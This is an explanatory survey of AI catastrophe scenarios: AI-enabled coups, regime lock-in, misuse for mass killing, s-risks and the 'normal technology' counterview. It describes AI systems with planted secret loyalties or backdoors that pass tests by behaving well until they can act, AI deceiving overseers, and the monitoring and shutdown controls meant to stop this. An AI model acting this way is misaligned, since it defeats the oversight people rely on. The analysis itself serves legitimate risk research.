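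O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth at people's expense. To change the incentives, they propose reforms that include capping resource use and favoring tools that leave people in charge instead of AI agents that act on their own. These reforms would reduce the pressure to replace people, but a country that adopted them alone could fall behind its rivals.

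### The missing resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper for treating people as onlookers. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse but give little weight to feedback that would slow the process. History has many examples of this slowing feedback. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI.

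Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose income depends on AI might become "AI-loyalists", while those who lost their jobs or independence might become "anti-AI radicals". Personal attachments could deepen the split. In one 2026 study, children formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak within days of meeting them. Some people who grow up with AI companions may defend them, and others may resent being told what to do by a machine. Countries would also diverge, since the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies.

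People may also respond to superintelligence before it arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of superintelligence could instead prevent it, by leading people to stop anyone from building it. Jedlička calls such a turning point a "social singularity", in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect the technology.

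This is a convincing case against a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt began. Organized labor's successes are also an uncertain guide, because they came when employers needed workers. Hollywood's writers had leverage because the studios still needed them to write scripts. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work early, before AI can replace the people resisting.

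A stronger objection to the claim that disempowerment would be worldwide is that countries differ, and one region might keep people in charge. Whether that region could stay independent would depend partly on how much growth it gave up. If its economy grew by 8 percent a year and its rivals' by 10 percent, a rival that started at the same size would be about 1.4 times as large after 20 years, and the region could probably cope with that gap. If it grew by 3 percent and its rivals by 30 percent, the rival would be about 105 times as large, and the region might have little chance of defending itself.

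## People who use superintelligence to seize power or to destroy

A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner would not start the kind of takeover MIRI fears, but its owner might use it to start one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei imagines a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million geniuses is about to appear. The geniuses are copies of his "powerful AI", and their country can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. Amodei thinks the adviser should worry about five risks:

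1. Autonomy: the geniuses might have hostile goals of their own.
2. Misuse for destruction: terrorists might get some of the geniuses to help them.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or company that controlled the geniuses might use them to dominate the world.
4. Economic disruption: even peaceful geniuses might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in a few hands.
5. Indirect effects: so much rapid change might destabilize society in other ways.

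Using superintelligence to seize power or to destroy requires AI that follows instructions. Amodei compares superintelligence to a country of geniuses, who in this case would be "mercenaries". He worries more about people seizing power than about terrorists, because a government might control all of the geniuses, while a terrorist could probably hire only a few.

### Why coups have needed many people

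*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI, which helps show what AI would change. Plotters need soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to pass on orders, and officials to keep the government running afterward. Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

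Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each member has a 1 percent chance of giving the plot away, a group of 10 has a 90 percent chance of staying secret, but a group of 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. Real plotters improve their odds by telling most soldiers very little until the last moment, but they still need those soldiers to obey.

People plotting a coup now have to persuade others to help them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those helpers. It lists three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to decisive abilities.

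### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Human soldiers and officials usually owe their loyalty to a constitution or a country, and many would disobey a plainly illegal order. A government could build AI soldiers and officials that obey every order from the head of state. It could introduce them openly and legally, perhaps to save money, years before anyone misused them. A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

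An AI system with a hidden loyalty seems to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. An executive at an AI company might plant such a loyalty during training, or a foreign intelligence service might do it by breaking into the company. If the company used that system to build its next one, the loyalty could pass to each new generation. If an army bought the company's systems to operate its weapons, whoever planted the loyalty could take control of those weapons.

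Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a sophisticated secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger. They consider simple backdoors already feasible. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would scheme for its hidden master in all sorts of situations, without needing a trigger. In June 2026 they judged that models still lacked the intelligence and independence to do this but might soon gain them. Such a model, like a misaligned one, could pass tests by behaving well until it had a chance to act.

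Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI with decisive abilities, such as hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a leader on how to gain power. A leader might also use AI to read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, or to spend years getting to know each citizen and slowly changing their opinions. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. A three-month head start matters little when progress is slow, but it could be decisive if AI did several years' worth of research in that time.

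A president who already commands an army could seize power with loyal machines alone, but a company executive would probably need machines with hidden loyalties or exclusive access to advanced AI. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines strong AI with autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance. He ranks democracies with leading AI second, because their safeguards against turning the army on the public could fail if only a few people are needed to operate the new tools. He puts undemocratic countries with large data centers third and AI companies last, because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

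Amodei, who runs an AI company, admits that it is awkward to include AI companies among those who might seize power. The possibility of hidden loyalties in AI systems is a good reason to rank companies higher, because their senior staff are better placed than almost anyone to build one in and could use it to gain access to a state's infrastructure.

### Why such a regime might never end

Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the successors quarreled, the people rebelled or a foreign army invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could prevent most of these endings. They count a feature of society as locked in once its likely long-run outcomes have narrowed greatly. A regime can therefore keep changing its laws and still be locked in, if the changes stay within narrow limits.

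Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, describes how AGI could keep a ruler's constitution in force. The ruler writes the constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The AGI either runs the country directly or settles disputes for police and military robots that obey the constitution. The ruler stores copies of the AGI in several places. The systems in use may change as they learn, so the regime regularly reloads the original AGI to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. The regime would not face a succession crisis, because the original enforcer would always be available.

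Keeping several digital copies makes the storage extremely reliable against random damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being damaged in a year, and once a year the regime compares them all and repairs any that differ from the majority. With five copies, the chance that most of them go bad in the same year is about one in 100,000. With 15, it is less than one in a trillion. These odds don't apply to sabotage, because someone who could alter one copy might be able to alter them all.

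A ruler might not have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might design its citizens, most of whom would probably be AI systems, to approve of it, so it would not need to spy on them. If society eventually discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the balance of power.

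### Whether the lock-in argument works

The claim about storage is sound, but the regime would still have to apply a perfectly preserved goal to situations its author never imagined. Madison's ghost would have to learn what the internet is before ruling on it, and whoever explained it could influence the ruling. If the original AGI learned enough to judge a very different world, it would no longer be quite the original. The regime's values could drift even if every copy stayed intact. This drift matters less than it might seem, because a regime that slowly misread its founder's wishes could still be a tyranny.

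Lasting forever is also much harder than lasting a long time. A regime with a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year has a 37 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for ten thousand. To become permanent, it has to keep reducing its yearly risk of falling.

MacAskill expects that a regime could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Rulers who were secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of falling were 10 percent in each of these periods, the regime would still end eventually, though it would have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years. If the chance instead started at 10 percent and halved each period, the regime would have an 81 percent chance of never falling. It is a guess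 that AI would keep reducing the danger that quickly.

Foreign rivals are one reason a regime might not last. A regime that ruled the world would have none, and MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI. Even if no single power dominated, a regime could last if new technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches once did this, but attackers eventually found ways around both. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be easy enough to defend that their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

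In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky identified lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this century could decide humanity's future. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but its conclusions are still about technology that nobody has built.

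The argument makes it plausible that a group with secure control of superintelligence could keep power for a very long time. It gives much less reason to think that any group will get that control. Whether the group's rule is permanent matters more for classifying the disaster than for the people living under it. A tyranny that lasted 300 years might not be an existential catastrophe, but people born in its first two centuries would spend their whole lives under it.

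### Destructive skill for people who have the motive

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability. People with the skill to cause a deadly epidemic usually have years of training, a stable career and a lot to lose, so very few of them want to cause one. There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs through the mail and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of the attackers Amodei mentions used a contagious disease, which he attributes to a lack of ability.

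AI could give people who want to kill on a large scale the skill to do it. Suppose that in a country of 300 million, one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and one in 100,000 has the skill. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.003, and Amodei thinks skilled people are, if anything, less likely to have the motive. If AI gave everyone the skill, 300 people would have both.

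AI is more dangerous than a library or search engine because it can help the user when something goes wrong. Amodei compares this to technical support that guides a customer through a difficult repair, except that the help might last for weeks or months. In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A tiny chance is still small after it doubles or triples, so these results are better evidence of a worrying trend than of an imminent attack.

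Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would use this help even if they had it. Most lone attackers are disturbed and impatient, and a disease might infect the attacker and can't easily be aimed at particular victims. But in the example above, if 99 percent of the 300 gave up or preferred another method, three would still be left. Some terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have also been very patient. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years, with deaths potentially in the millions. Killing everyone would be far harder, though a RAND study of routes to extinction did not rule it out.

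### What the two scenarios assume

A permanent seizure of power requires that:

1. AI can replace most of the soldiers, police and officials a ruler depends on.
2. It obeys whoever controls it, even when the orders are illegal.
3. One group gets far better AI than its opponents, or takes control of the AI they rely on.
4. Courts, legislatures and employees notice too late or can't stop it.
5. The regime then keeps getting more secure, and no outside power can remove it.

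Mass killing by a small group has different requirements:

1. AI gives unskilled people enough practical help to carry out an attack.
2. At least one of them wants mass death and persists until the end.
3. The safeguards on AI fail, or the attacker finds a system without any.
4. Other defenses don't contain the attack in time.

Even if alignment were solved, people could still use superintelligence to seize power or to destroy, and a coup could become easier. A dictator who suspects that a robot army might turn on its commander has a good reason not to build one, and reliable alignment would remove that reason.

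A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI were misaligned, it could take the power for itself. That risk isn't a dependable protection against coups, because a reckless plotter might go ahead anyway. Human coups and AI takeovers are therefore partly the same problem, and preventing coup attempts would reduce the risk of both.

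Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including their owners, as Davidson and colleagues propose. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they disobey orders. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal or plant an exception to it, so outsiders would need to be able to check for such changes. Building AI that sometimes overrules the people in charge is also uncomfortable for anyone who fears misalignment, because a system that wrongly decided its lawful overseers were staging a coup might resist them.

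### Rival powers, institutional checks and defensive AI

Other countries might stop a would-be world dictator by threatening nuclear retaliation. Amodei isn't confident that this would work against a country of geniuses, which might find ways to disable an enemy's nuclear forces. A conquest that relied on propaganda and surveillance might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense.

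Rivals with comparable AI could defend themselves better, using drones against drones and better security against hackers. How long their AI stays comparable depends on how fast AI improves. If ability doubles every six months, a country six months ahead has a twofold advantage. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same lead gives a 64-fold advantage. Even a stable balance would protect countries only from one another. Amodei fears a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers keep each other in check while each represses its own people.

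Protection from one's own government has to come from laws and institutions. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent bodies oversee the most advanced AI projects and that no small group have sole access to the best systems. An army could also buy AI from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would affect only some of the army's weapons. The other systems could then defend the constitution, if their developers had built them to do so. These safeguards are much easier to set up while the army still consists mostly of people, because a leader who already has an obedient machine army can ignore new rules.

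Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips to China, to use AI for their own defense, and to ban its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. These remedies partly conflict, since a democracy strong enough to contain every autocracy could also become an autocracy itself. Amodei accepts this and compares democracies to an immune system, which people need even though it can attack the body. His plan depends on the limits democracies put on themselves, and he notes that some of their existing safeguards are already eroding.

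AI companies can guard against mass killing by training their models to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs that block dangerous answers. In some of Anthropic's models, these programs account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, so Amodei thinks the law may eventually have to require such protection. Other defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic genes, don't depend on AI companies, but they currently have large gaps. In one MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus.

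AI could help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks earlier, but Amodei expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology because diseases spread by themselves and vaccinating millions of people takes an organized campaign. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

Measures against terrorism can make a coup more likely, and vice versa. Restricting the most capable AI to a few trusted organizations keeps it away from terrorists but gives those organizations the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Releasing it to everyone would prevent a monopoly but make it available to anyone who wanted to kill. A compromise would be to let several competing, accountable institutions use the most dangerous abilities while withholding them from the public. That could reduce both dangers as long as the institutions remained independent of one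 another.

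## Outcomes worse than extinction

Some researchers think a superintelligence could do worse than cause extinction, by filling the future with minds in misery. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) begins with judgments people make about their own lives. In one study, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients didn't necessarily have these conditions, so people who choose euthanasia are better evidence that a life can be worse than death. If it can, a civilization full of such lives might be worse than no civilization. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks has a "hellish" category, more severe than "terminal", but he put no concrete outcomes in it.

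### What counts as an s-risk

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean large compared with the future suffering that people can expect to influence. Sotala and Gloor instead require vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. Factory farming kills about 70 billion land animals a year, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, but it doesn't qualify because an s-risk would have to involve suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

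A future can be an s-risk even if most people in it are happy. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They call this an s-risk, but not an existential risk, since only one being in ten billion is unhappy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk.

Whether such a future is worse than extinction depends on the total value of all the lives lived. In a simple calculation by Sotala and Gloor, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and never existing as 0. If there are three unhappy lives for every two happy ones over all of time, the total is negative and extinction would have been better. If there are three unhappy lives for every five happy ones, the total is positive, however many people are miserable.

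*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product, as when an economy runs on software workers that learn through pain because that is efficient. In an agential s-risk, somebody wants to cause harm, for example a sadistic ruler with billions of digital prisoners. A natural s-risk can arise without a powerful agent, for example if wild animals on many planets are starving or dying of disease. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since there is no sign of life beyond Earth.

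### Suffering workers and simulated minds

Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behavior. A superintelligence that cares only about getting work done might give pain to its robots or software workers for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might feel little joy to make up for it. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific useful responses, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted its workers to do fixed jobs would have little use for joy. But it might also find a way for them to correct mistakes without feeling anything, and the philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could be motivated entirely by different degrees of bliss.

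Simulations are another possible source of suffering. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for cases such as an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, studies them and then deletes them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life, including hunger and predators. DiGiovanni notes that more detailed simulations would give better forecasts but could also make the simulated beings sentient.

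One published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them were suffering, there would be more than a million times as many suffering minds as there are people alive today.

Nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. Few programs might suffer if it takes a particular kind of self-awareness, but if simple algorithms are enough, an indifferent AI could accidentally create vast numbers of suffering minds. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that if people wrongly dismiss the possibility that AI can suffer, billions or trillions of AI systems could work endlessly without relief.

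### How a superintelligence could prevent suffering

Competition could produce terrible lives even without a superintelligence. Bostrom describes a world in which most workers are emulated human brains, and adds that anxious or unhappy ones might be the most productive. A company that refused to use them would then lose to one that did. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on well-being and productivity happening to go together.

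A superintelligence with no rivals could forbid such practices everywhere, so nobody would be at a disadvantage for giving them up. It could also ban cruelty as entertainment, such as war games full of conscious characters. Both depend on it having the right goals. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to run without rules. Some owners would almost certainly use theirs for torture. Stopping them would take the same power that a permanent tyranny would need.

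### Threats between powerful agents

Rivals could extort an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to cause it. Suppose one superintelligence wants to prevent suffering and another only wants territory. The second could threaten to torment a billion minds unless the first gives it a few galaxies. It has no interest in tormenting anyone, but if the first refuses, it might carry out the threat to make its next one credible.

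Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both would be better off with one. If two AIs each insist on 60 percent of a territory, they can't both get it and may go to war, even though either split would be better for both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies how AI systems could limit the damage from such failures if their decisions could depend on each other's inner workings.

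One proposed defense is a surrogate goal, which redirects threats toward something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

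Researchers tested a surrogate goal in language models across 101 scenarios. The goal was to respond to a threat to burn money as if it were an ordinary threat. Further training and a three-step method both worked much better than simply telling a model to adopt the goal. In the three-step method, the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects.

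A superintelligence might similarly be built to mind some harmless event as much as torture. Its opponent would have to believe that it did, which could be hard to establish between two systems good at deception. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, Alice also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so she might still choose the advertisements. They suggest making the agent less likely to give in to the advertisement threat.

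### The near miss

If an AI's goals are almost right, a small error could matter a great deal, because the AI would care about minds, which an AI that wanted only paperclips would treat just as tools or obstacles. Brian Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In the first, an AI has a perfect formula for human values, but an error reverses its sign, and the AI creates the worst world it can. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. In the second, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands happiness and fills the universe with minds that have depression or severe anxiety.

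Sign errors do happen. DiGiovanni describes an OpenAI language model that was supposed to avoid answers people rated poorly but, because of a bug, learned to produce as many of them as possible. Little was at stake, and developers could guard against this particular mistake by having separate teams check the goal.

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why even a tiny chance of reversal might matter. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that successfully minimized suffering could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the reversed goal of maximizing suffering would create all that is possible. If the chance of reversal is above one in a million, giving an AI the goal of minimizing suffering does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion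 is right.

The argument implies that the risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment research, because AI would be nowhere near human values at one extreme and fully aligned at the other. Nobody knows whether further progress would now raise or lower the risk. But near misses are only one source of suffering, and Tomasik doubts that they make almost-aligned AI more dangerous overall than indifferent AI. An almost-aligned AI might at least avoid causing the worst agony, while an indifferent one would simulate torture whenever it was useful.

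Yudkowsky has proposed building AI that never contains a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not make it pursue anything worse than death. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. They warn against choosing "reduce suffering" as the fallback, because rival AIs could then create suffering to pressure the system.

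### What each route assumes

The case for treating s-risks as a worst case has three main assumptions:

1. Digital minds can suffer.
2. The future is very large, with far more minds than have lived so far.
3. Scale matters morally, so a trillion miserable lives are much worse than a million.

The third requirement applies equally to every route because it concerns only how bad the outcome is. The other requirements vary by route.

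| Route | Digital minds can suffer | The future is very large | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering workers | Needed | Needed | Pain is useful, and whoever is in charge doesn't care enough to avoid it |
| Simulated minds | Needed | Needed, but one star might be enough | Detailed simulations are useful, and their operators are indifferent |
| Threats | Not needed if the victims are biological | Needed | One side cares about suffering, and bargaining fails |
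| Near miss | Not needed if the AI creates biological minds | Needed | Alignment almost succeeds |
| Sadism or revenge | Not needed if the victims are biological | Needed | Someone who wants to cause suffering gains great power |
| Wildlife on other planets | Not needed | Needed | Nobody protects the animals |

Without digital suffering, the remaining routes would need huge numbers of living bodies, which take far more resources than software. The first assumption therefore matters a great deal, even where the table doesn't strictly require it.

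### Weighing suffering against lost happiness

People who accept all three assumptions can still disagree about priorities. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, so they see the loss of trillions of happy lives as a catastrophe and might accept much suffering to avoid it. Others think it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to fail to create a happy one.

Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Suppose human survival would bring an average of 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone who thinks 10 units of happiness make up for one of suffering has a strong reason to prevent extinction, while someone who requires 1,000 should put improving the future ahead of preventing extinction.

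Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, bases an argument on whether the people put at risk have consented. A driver rushing an injured person to the hospital may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but shouldn't do so just to increase a passenger's pleasure. Knutsson thinks securing a vast, happy future is more like the second case. In Knutsson's view, never being born harms nobody, so a planet that stays lifeless is no disaster. If the future went badly, however, the victims would not have agreed to the gamble, and they would be different people from those who would have enjoyed the good future.

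A strict version of this argument would condemn having children at all, because every parent exposes a child to some risk of terrible suffering without the child's consent. Knutsson avoids the strict version by allowing good enough reasons to override the lack of consent, but a flourishing civilization might be such a reason. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that it is notoriously difficult to build a consistent theory in which adding happy people is morally neutral. The utilitarian view has a problem too, since it implies that enough happy people could justify any number of others being tortured.

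### How likely these outcomes are

Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction. DiGiovanni, writing later, thinks the worst ones are much less likely. Hardly anyone wants to maximize suffering, and there is no direct evidence that suffering will occur on this scale. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, says people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because it is cheap, and would stop if meat grown from cells were cheaper.

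80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that atrocities have been so common throughout history that it would be suspicious if they had just ended, especially since past societies often failed to recognize their own. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, but they reject the million-to-one ratio that some prominent effective altruists have suggested to them.

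They also point out that many unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome, as MIRI argues about takeover attempts. If digital minds can suffer, ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total of about 40 percent. But if all ten routes require digital minds that can suffer, and there is only a one in ten chance that such minds are possible, the total falls to about 4 percent. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, put the chance of AI systems capable of suffering far lower, at about one in a million, but thought such systems might instantly suffer far more than all factory-farmed animals ever have.

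### Whether preventing extinction makes s-risks worse

In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space colonization to increase total suffering. If he is right, helping humanity survive long enough to colonize space would also increase suffering. Neither Tomasik nor Althaus and Gloor conclude that people should oppose humanity's survival. They recommend cooperating with people who want a large future and working to make it a good one.

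How preventing extinction affects the risk of vast suffering depends on what would cause the extinction. If a pandemic killed everyone, no civilization from Earth would spread suffering to other stars, so preventing the pandemic keeps both the best and worst futures possible. A misaligned AI that killed everyone could still colonize space and fill it with suffering workers, so preventing its takeover might reduce the risks of both extinction and vast suffering.

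Survival would also give people time to improve their moral views, and the philosopher William MacAskill considers this a reason to prioritize preventing extinction. DiGiovanni answers that people might settle distant stars before they had reflected much, and would then be too far apart to agree on rules against cruelty.

Alignment would make an indifferent AI less likely, but it could also lead to near misses or give a cruel ruler a reliable tool. An AI might also faithfully adopt flawed values. Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that such an AI could expand factory farming and make present attitudes permanent.

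Knutsson would limit efforts against extinction to those that don't increase the risk of large-scale suffering. Many efforts still qualify, such as preventing major wars and keeping sadistic people out of power. DiGiovanni thinks research on cooperation between AI systems is a more dependable way to reduce s-risks than general alignment work. Few people do this research. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which specializes in it, hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

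## The case against planning around superintelligence

The scenarios so far assume that AI will far exceed human ability and that this will give someone, or the AI itself, enormous power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the best-known alternative view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving, but they doubt that ability turns into power so easily. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They think policies designed to contain a superintelligence would do real harm if AI turns out to be normal.

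### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organizations start using the products and change how they work. Most benefits and harms come with adoption, and a laboratory breakthrough doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

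Suppose a new medical ability takes two years to invent, three to turn into a dependable product and ten for hospitals to reorganize around. If AI cut the first stage to one month, the whole process would still take about 13 years, down from 15.

Electricity followed this pattern. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the benefits of electricity still hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently.

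AI products are slow to develop when their mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Many organizations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI has to learn it separately in each one.

Test scores can hide this slowness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is what language models are good at. A similar example comes from medicine, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reported in 2025 that the clinic had hired 55 percent more radiologists since Hinton's prediction.

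In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their thesis, because they never predicted that AI would stop improving. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related complaint in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare AGI, as much speculative writing portrays it, to an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, because AGI is supposed to dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress.

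In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that AI will be adopted slowly, along with five other claims. The comparison with electricity does have an obvious weakness, because an AI as capable as a good factory manager could redesign the factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. It might also learn a job the way a new employee does, without the company having to reorganize first. But it would still need permission to act, and laws and professional rules could take years to change.

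### Power without superior intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and think it depends on much more than intelligence. An October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show took its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, from that claim. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people using AI, and expect AI to have no great advantage over those people.

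They make an exception for tasks like chess, where fast calculation matters so much that a human partner adds little. They expect few important tasks to be like this. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, who could work in teams and use simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim is about trained forecasters with good tools and data. Much of what decides an election is chance, so they expect extra computing power to help far less than it does in chess. An AI that clearly beat these forecasters year after year would refute that prediction.

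Even if the prediction is right, a superintelligence might not need to be more persuasive than the best human. It could talk to millions of people at once, pay some of them, and steal what they wouldn't give it. The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that the AI is helping them. If a company's most capable system worked against it, the company would have to defend itself with weaker tools.

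Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI systems from gaining that much power. MIRI, by contrast, expects a capable enough system to gain power whatever people do, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access its job requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible where possible, and build in automatic shutdowns. They also expect companies to extend trust to AI systems gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

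MIRI warns that a system might pass these early tests by behaving well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can deceive people but consider this an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a system's inner workings and that better AI can help them detect deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks low priority. The asteroid example arguably supports that objection, since a 2 percent chance of impact was a good reason to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research but oppose drastic restrictions in the meantime.

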